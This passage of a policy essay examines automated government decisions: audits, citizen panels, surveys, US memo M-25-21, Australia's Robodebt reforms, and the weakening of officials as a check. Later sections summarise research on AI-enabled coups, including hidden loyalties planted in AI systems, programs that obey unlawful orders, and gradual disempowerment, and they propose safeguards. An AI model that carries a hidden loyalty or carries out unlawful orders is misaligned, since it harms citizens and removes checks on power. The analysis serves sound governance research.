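A cheap audit can still measure the wrong thing. Caputo hopes that researchers will eventually be able to inspect a model's internal workings and confirm that it pursues the goals of the statute, which could make some of the paperwork unnecessary. These methods are still developing, but agencies have to decide now. A simpler protection would be to make judicial deference depend on results, not just on complete documents. A court would presume a system sound only if an outsider had drawn a recent sample of live decisions, checked refusals and vulnerable groups separately, and found error rates below a limit set in advance.

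### Himmelreich's case against democratising AI

An audit can measure how many honest tenants a cut-off harms, but somebody has to decide how many are too many. One popular proposal is to "democratise AI" by involving more of the public in designing and running it. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that AI creates no new need for legitimation and that wider participation would duplicate the work of existing institutions. It would also use a lot of resources, which leads to injustices of its own, and it could be morally short-sighted, overlooking some problems and creating others. Himmelreich also does not think it is the right kind of response to the injustices that lead people to call for it, and proposes making the existing administration more democratic instead.

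The point about resources is strong. If 18 people spent five days on each of the 445 high-impact uses in the American inventory, that would take about 40,000 person-days. Paying them would help, but a cleaner with two jobs would still find it harder to attend than a retired official. The people a system harms most might also have to keep explaining their hardship to the people who run it.

Wielinga and Buijsman respond to this worry about exploitation by arguing that participation matters even when it does not improve the result, because people should have a say in the rules that govern what they do. This suggests that saving money is not a sufficient reason to exclude tenants from choosing a cut-off, though it would not justify a jury for every program.

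The claim about duplication depends on existing institutions knowing what the software does. Amsterdam's elected councillors learned of the Smart Check pilot only in the month it was due to start, and the Robodebt proposal that went to the Australian cabinet did not mention averaging. Himmelreich could answer that these are reasons to inform councillors and ministers rather than set up a new body, and informing them would indeed be cheaper. A panel of citizens seems most useful where elected members have the facts but little contact with the people affected.

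### What citizens' panels have achieved

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports on two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors heard from experts and considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, screening job applicants and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme. They generally favoured accuracy over explanation in the two medical cases, but valued an explanation at least as much as accuracy in the other two. The British data protection regulator, which had helped commission the juries, used their conclusions in its guidance on explaining AI decisions.

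The juries showed that ordinary people can make distinctions that a general rule on transparency would miss, but they considered hypothetical systems and had no power over a real one. Amsterdam's Participation Council dealt with a real system, Smart Check, and persuaded the city to drop some of its features but not to stop the project. In both cases, citizens influenced how officials would use a technology more than whether they would use it.

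An agency could give a panel more influence without letting it make the decision. The housing office might show a panel of tenants, taxpayers and caseworkers how many honest tenants each of the two cut-offs would suspend, then ask them to choose between the two. The responsible official would have to publish a reason for rejecting their choice, and parliament could ask about it.

### Which automated decisions people accept

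Surveys reach far more people than panels do. *In AI we trust?* (Araujo et al., 2020) reports an experiment with 958 people in the Netherlands. Participants read about decisions in the media, health or justice and were told that either AI or a human expert had made them. People worried about the risks of automated decisions in general and disagreed about whether such decisions were fair or useful. But when they judged a specific decision, they often rated AI at least as highly as the expert.

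People seem warier when the decision is political. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, asked 572 people about different ways of deciding the EU's budget. Participants considered the existing process, run by politicians, the most democratic. They rated how the process worked and what it produced about as highly when a computer advised the politicians, but they tended to regard decisions by the computer alone as illegitimate.

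Australian opinion looks more hostile in Chaney (2026), *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, a policy paper by the independent MP Kate Chaney. Of 761 people surveyed in her constituency, more than 80% were uncomfortable with the government using automated systems to help make decisions, and nearly 85% wanted human oversight of every decision. People who answer an MP's survey are likely to care more than most about the subject, so the figures do not represent Australia. The question was also general, while the Dutch ratings were of particular decisions, which may explain part of the difference.

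These results can help an agency predict where it will meet resistance and what it will need to explain. They cannot show that it is entitled to automate, since people can be wrong about whether a power is legitimate. The participants also did not risk losing their rent money, and an average across 958 people is weak evidence about the few who depend on a benefit. Starke and Lünich's participants accepted a process in which politicians kept the final say, but we cannot learn from a survey whether the person with the final say in a real office has the time and authority to use it.

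### The American rules in practice

Two countries are working out how many of these checks to impose on their agencies. The United States relies on memorandum M-25-21, which OMB issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, the category used in the inventory. Systems that judge benefit claims or detect benefit fraud are presumed to be high-impact. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, costs and likely effects on people's rights. Somebody in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and, "when appropriate", give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

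Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or safely stop using the system, but an agency's chief AI officer can exempt a limited pilot or waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations. An official can also determine in writing that a use presumed to be high-impact does not qualify as such, because the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision. Agencies must publish summaries of these determinations and waivers.

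FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the deadline and reported what it found in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had withdrawn four others from deployment. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact. The Department of Homeland Security, whose agents use an app to identify people from photographs, had published no update.

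The reclassifications may be correct, since an office assistant seldom decides anybody's rights, but each agency chooses its own category and benefits from the lighter one. The Small Business Administration, which lends to small firms, had identified no high-impact uses. In September its inspector general said the agency needed to classify its AI uses better, as FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports. The government's personnel office has gone further and told agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OMB's own list includes "pre-employment screening" where the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision, so the classification of a hiring tool depends largely on what counts as support.

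The Federation of American Scientists warns that leaving each agency to build its own safeguards will protect people unevenly, because small agencies with little money may run some of the systems that matter most to poor people. The memorandum sets the same minimum requirements for every agency, which is more than many governments have, but it doesn't provide for an outsider to routinely check whether the tests were any good.

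### Australia's unfinished framework

In Recommendation 17.1, the Robodebt Royal Commission called on the Australian government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) records that officials then spoke to 46 organisations and individuals, including disability and welfare groups, and received more than 40 submissions by January 2025. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the government has since asked the Attorney-General to develop the framework. In the meantime, agencies follow a policy on the responsible use of AI, which requires an internal register, an impact assessment and an accountable official for each use. Chaney points out that the policy does not cover fixed-rule software such as Robodebt and the aged-care tool.

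On 7 September 2026 Chaney introduced a bill to replace this with one standard for the whole government. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that organisations for older people and for people with disabilities called for similar safeguards. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page that tracks the bill's progress, records no further stage after that day. The framework in Chaney's policy paper, on which the bill is based, differs from the current rules in both countries:

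| | US memorandum M-25-21 | Australia's current AI policy | Chaney's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Instruction to agencies | Government policy | Act of Parliament |
| Covers fixed-rule software | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment before launch | High-impact AI | AI | All automated decision systems |
| Register | Public | Internal | Public |
| Who checks compliance | Mainly the agency itself | Agencies report to a central digital agency | An independent body, such as the Ombudsman |

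Chaney also proposes publishing how each system works, including the results of tests before launch, and requiring a person to check every high-risk decision, with the power to change it. These checks could become hurried approvals that catch few errors. The paper allows lighter duties for low-risk decisions, so the workload would depend largely on how the law defined high risk.

Chaney attributes Robodebt's survival to a lack of proper independent oversight. The Commonwealth Ombudsman did investigate the scheme in 2017, but an official misled the investigation. The Ombudsman criticised the system's fairness and usability but accepted the debts as accurate on the information available, and did not address whether averaging was lawful. Giving the same office a statute to enforce would help only if its staff could take the code and a sample of files and recalculate the debts themselves.

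## Keeping government answerable when few officials are left

Outside investigators usually depend on people inside an agency. The government lawyers who doubted income averaging in 2014 did not stop Robodebt, but they left advice that investigators could later read. If software replaced most of the civil service, there might be nobody left to have such doubts or write them down. Citizens could then lose control of the state as a whole even if each automated decision passed its own tests.

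### What officials prevent by being there

Officials can refuse an unlawful order. American soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president, and civil servants have a right to refuse them, though *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the exact extent of this right is unclear. Officials can also warn a journalist or a legislator, delay until a court has ruled, or remember years later what a minister told them to do.

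In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals turned the dismissal into a public scandal, and within two weeks the government had appointed another prosecutor.

Fear of punishment gives even an unprincipled official a reason to refuse illegal orders. Immunity rules block many lawsuits against American officials, but prosecutors can still charge them with crimes. Software faces no comparable punishment. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an AI agent that is loyal to whoever it works for and obeys the law only when breaking it might get that person into trouble.

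They give the example of a warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a disrespectful prisoner's medicine. Going without it permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue, because the system is not a legal person, the medical staff believed the forged note, and the state may be immune.

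An unlawful order is also more likely to meet a refusal when it needs many officials. If it needs 200, and each independently has a 2% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.98 to the power of 200, or just under 2%. If 200 copies of one program with the same 2% chance of refusing do the work instead, they will tend to respond alike, so the chance that none refuses is close to 98%. Real officials influence one another, and a single refusal may not stop an order. Officials kept Robodebt running for about four years. But a leader who needs 200 people still has to worry about what they will do.

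### Why rulers need citizens

Rulers also depend on people who do not work for them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states have served their citizens partly because they need citizens' work, taxes and military service. They draw on Charles Tilly, who thought this dependence had made governments more responsive. A state that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Tax collection relies on most people paying voluntarily, and even a dictator needs people to staff the police.

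Governments that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, depend much less on their citizens. They can often buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without giving anyone else much say. AI could put other governments in a similar position. Suppose taxes on workers supply $70 of every $100 that a government raises. If a fifth of workers go on strike, the government loses $14. If AI companies pay so much of the tax that workers supply only $5, it loses $1 from the same strike.

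The comparison with oil has limits. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Governments in many democracies still court retired people because they vote. Both examples suggest that elections can protect people whose labour the state does not need. However, retired people live among working voters who expect to retire one day, and no democracy has yet had to manage without most of its people's work.

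### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Applied to the state, the argument of Kulveit and colleagues has six premises:

1. States now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. Two things keep them doing so: deliberate control, such as voting, and the state's dependence on human work and cooperation.
3. If AI does the work, both weaken. Strikes and protests lose their force, and politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and even what the law is.
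4. States already have some incentives that harm people, such as the incentive to suppress opposition, and AI lets them act on these more effectively.
5. The economy, culture and the state influence one another, so a loss of human control in one spreads to the others.
6. If people lose influence over all three together, they may permanently lose the power to command resources or even to meet their basic needs.

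A government can lose most of its officials without anyone planning it. Agencies automate because software costs less than staff, works all night, and does not take bribes or build a power base of its own. A government that hesitates to automate may also fall behind its rivals.

Much depends on how far the second premise is true. If voting is the main thing that keeps a state answerable, the state could automate its offices and still answer to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think the state's dependence on people may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a state without it. The lack of such a state also makes the claim hard to test. They propose tracking warning signs, such as how large a part AI plays in making policy and running the security forces, and whether democratic procedures still change what governments do.

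The fifth premise is that if AI took most jobs, the obvious remedy of taxing AI companies to pay everybody an income would weaken people's influence over the state. They would depend for their living on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

The sixth premise is the boldest, and the history of taxes and armies supports it least. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, in which crime falls, benefits arrive promptly and elections take place on schedule, but voters have little effect on what the government does. That outcome alone would be a serious concern for anyone asking on what terms citizens have reason to accept automated government.

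*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, notes that both combine uninterrupted progress in AI with a gradual loss of human power. This combination is open to doubt, because a country whose courts, tax offices and power supply were failing might not be able to keep improving its AI. However, the argument about officials only requires AI to improve until it can replace most agency staff. If progress stopped after they had been replaced, they might not be brought back.

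### A workforce loyal to one leader

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers what could happen if somebody deliberately planned to take power. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, who can make one fail by refusing. AI systems able to do their jobs would remove that obstacle. The paper describes three dangers. A head of government could openly deploy systems that obey only him, an insider could hide a loyalty in systems that other people then adopt, or a small group could keep the most powerful AI for itself.

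The open route most resembles ordinary administration because each step can look reasonable. A government might replace caseworkers, then tax inspectors, then police analysts, each time with software that follows the ministry's instructions. Citizens usually want a civil service to obey ministers. The danger is that the software may obey even unlawful orders, which would be hard to notice until somebody gave one.

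This is a forecast, and its most dramatic version requires AI that can do the work of an army. But even without military power, an automated benefits system could stop payments to every household in a district that had voted for the opposition, a task that once needed many cooperative officials.

### What elections, courts and records still do

One objection is that elections, courts and legislatures would survive the loss of officials. Voters could still dismiss a government that abused its software, and judges could order it to stop. Kulveit and colleagues reply that institutions influence one another. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes. Judges also cannot carry out their own orders. If a court tells the housing office to resume payments, the office's systems have to put the court's order above the minister's. Officials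 have usually done this, but a program will do it only if somebody designed it to.

Officials whom voters cannot remove can also obstruct the governments that voters elect. If any one of 200 officials could block a lawful policy, and each had an independent 2% chance of doing so, about 98% of policies would fail. A good check therefore has to stop unlawful orders without also stopping lawful ones that officials merely dislike. Human civil servants do not always respect this distinction.

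Software could make abuse easier to detect. A minister's telephone call may leave no trace, but a system can record every instruction, who gave it and what happened next. An auditor could search a million records for the day somebody lowered the fraud cut-off. This works only if the government cannot alter the records and outsiders have the right to read them. Agencies can still withhold information, as American ones did during the GAO's audit of DOGE. Automatically copying the records to an institution outside the government's control would make them much harder to hide.

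### The United States after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The United States is changing its officials' job security while its agencies adopt AI. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices business practices, although the law allowed commissioners to be dismissed only for cause, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld her dismissal 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect such officials.

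In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the decision to let the president fire members of dozens of commissions without cause. On the same day, the Supreme Court upheld job protections for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the institution's distinct history. The Court did not decide whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officials. That question may extend to the administrative law judges who hear people's claims against agencies, so the answer could affect benefit appeals. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the broad language of the *Slaughter* ruling contains no explicit exception for civil servants, though other precedents protect them.

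The administration has also acted directly on career staff. Caputo describes a February 2026 rule that created a category of policy-related posts, called Schedule Policy/Career, whose holders lose the usual dismissal procedures and appeals. An order in June put the rule into effect. An earlier order had required agencies to prepare large-scale layoffs.

The best argument for these changes is democratic, since voters elect the president, and he can hardly answer for officials he cannot remove. The U.S. Supreme Court reads the Constitution as creating a hierarchy under one chief "with whom the buck stops". If a commission adopts an unpopular policy, voters now know whom to blame. Easier dismissal could also help agencies remove people who perform poorly or obstruct lawful policies. The February rule's stated aims are performance, accountability and responsiveness.

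Opponents reply that Congress gave these commissions wide powers on the understanding that they would be independent. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the ruling expands the president's control over bodies "once seen as a check on his powers". In a dissent quoted in FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the president "emerges with far greater power than ever before". Slaughter said that presidents could now replace watchdogs with "lapdogs". Caputo also cites research finding that more independent agencies are more capable, though this may be because capable agencies win more independence.

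None of these measures makes an unlawful order lawful. An official can still refuse one, but she is now more likely to lose her job for it. Until now, a president who dismissed her also had to find a replacement, who might refuse as well. If an AI system can do her work, he no longer needs a replacement. Easier dismissal and automation together weaken officials as a check more than either would alone. It is too early to say how far this has gone, because the federal inventory counts uses of AI, not the posts that AI has replaced.

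### Four safeguards

People who worry about an obedient automated state have proposed several ways to restrain it. They differ most in who gets to say what the law requires:

| Safeguard | Who decides what the law requires | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that refuse unlawful orders | The system, until a court or another body corrects it | Repeated attempts, or a leader who controls how it reads the law |
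| Published instructions | Courts, legislators and the public | Secret instructions, or a system that does not follow the published ones |
| Control split between institutions | Whoever holds the second key, with courts settling disputes | Deadlock, or one leader gaining both keys |
| Enough trained staff to work by hand | Each official, subject to superiors and courts | Dismissals, or skills that fade without practice |

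O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to serve the people they work for only within the law. An agent would have to pass tests showing that it follows the law before it took on government work that could threaten life or liberty. The law would give agents duties without making them legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), which evaluates the proposal, compares this status with that of Spain's entities without legal personality. If an obedient program were given an illegal order, all 200 copies of it would carry the order out, whereas copies of a law-abiding program would all refuse, more uniformly than any civil service could.

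The system still needs a way to tell what is lawful. If it relies on its own reading, it may reach eccentric conclusions and act on them everywhere at once. It could predict how a court would rule, but many rules that bind the executive never come before a court. The president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require an AI agent to reject one. The view of presidential control in *Trump v. Slaughter* would help a president who objected to such a requirement, though the case did not concern this question. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that randomly chosen panels of judges settle disputes about the law for AI agents, so that no single judge could redirect all of them. More than forty scholars discussed the wider proposal in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop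 on Law-Following AI* (2026) records their ideas without claiming a consensus.

A narrow duty to refuse seems the most workable. The system would refuse to do what a court has forbidden or a statute plainly prohibits, and would send doubtful orders to a named official who could approve them in writing. This would limit the damage when the system misread the law, and would not block lawful but unpopular policies.

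Testing cannot guarantee that a system will refuse every unlawful order, as O'Keefe and colleagues accept. Suppose an agency gives a system 1,000 unlawful orders and it refuses them all. Statistically, it might still obey as many as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a leader whose staff could reword an order 1,000 times would have about a 95% chance of getting it through. A human official would remember the earlier attempts and probably tell somebody. An automated system needs a permanent record of refused orders that an outside body can see.

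Publishing the instructions lets other people spot a problem before anyone gives an unlawful order. If the housing office's system were instructed to "follow the minister's reading of the law, even against a court", a tenant's lawyer or an opposition politician could challenge the instruction immediately. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that private developers might have to disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably, and the case for such disclosure is even stronger for government systems. Police and intelligence agencies could reasonably keep some operational details secret, but not the rule about whose orders prevail. Auditors would also need access to the system itself, because publication would not reveal a hidden loyalty. Caputo's audit proposals offer one model for this.

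Control of an automated system could be split between two institutions. The housing office would give its system daily tasks, while a separate institution would have to approve any change to the system's legal limits. Davidson and colleagues similarly want several independent institutions to have access to the most capable systems. In the United States, *Slaughter* makes this harder, because a commissioner whom the president can dismiss at will has little independence. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still prescribe general procedures and could require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. A requirement to test systems and publish their instructions may therefore be easier to defend in court than a rule protecting an official from dismissal. However, the president could veto such a requirement, and a supermajority rule can also prevent an agency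 from acting at all.

Trained staff let a court or legislature switch off a system without ending service to the people who depend on it. Suppose an agency handles a million claims a year and an official can decide 1,000. Replacing the software would take 1,000 officials, but 100 could handle the most urgent tenth of claims during a shutdown. At $80,000 each, they would cost $8 million a year, or $8 for each of the million claims. While the software is running, they could decide a random share of real claims, which would keep up their skills and give them a chance to notice when the software went wrong.

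Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on automation to be stopgaps, because the more efficiency a limit sacrifices, the greater the pressure to get round it. A reserve of 100 people whose work seems to duplicate the software's would be easy to cut in the next budget. A legislature could protect the reserve by setting a minimum number of trained staff in the statute that authorises the system, and by making that authority lapse if the agency falls below the minimum.
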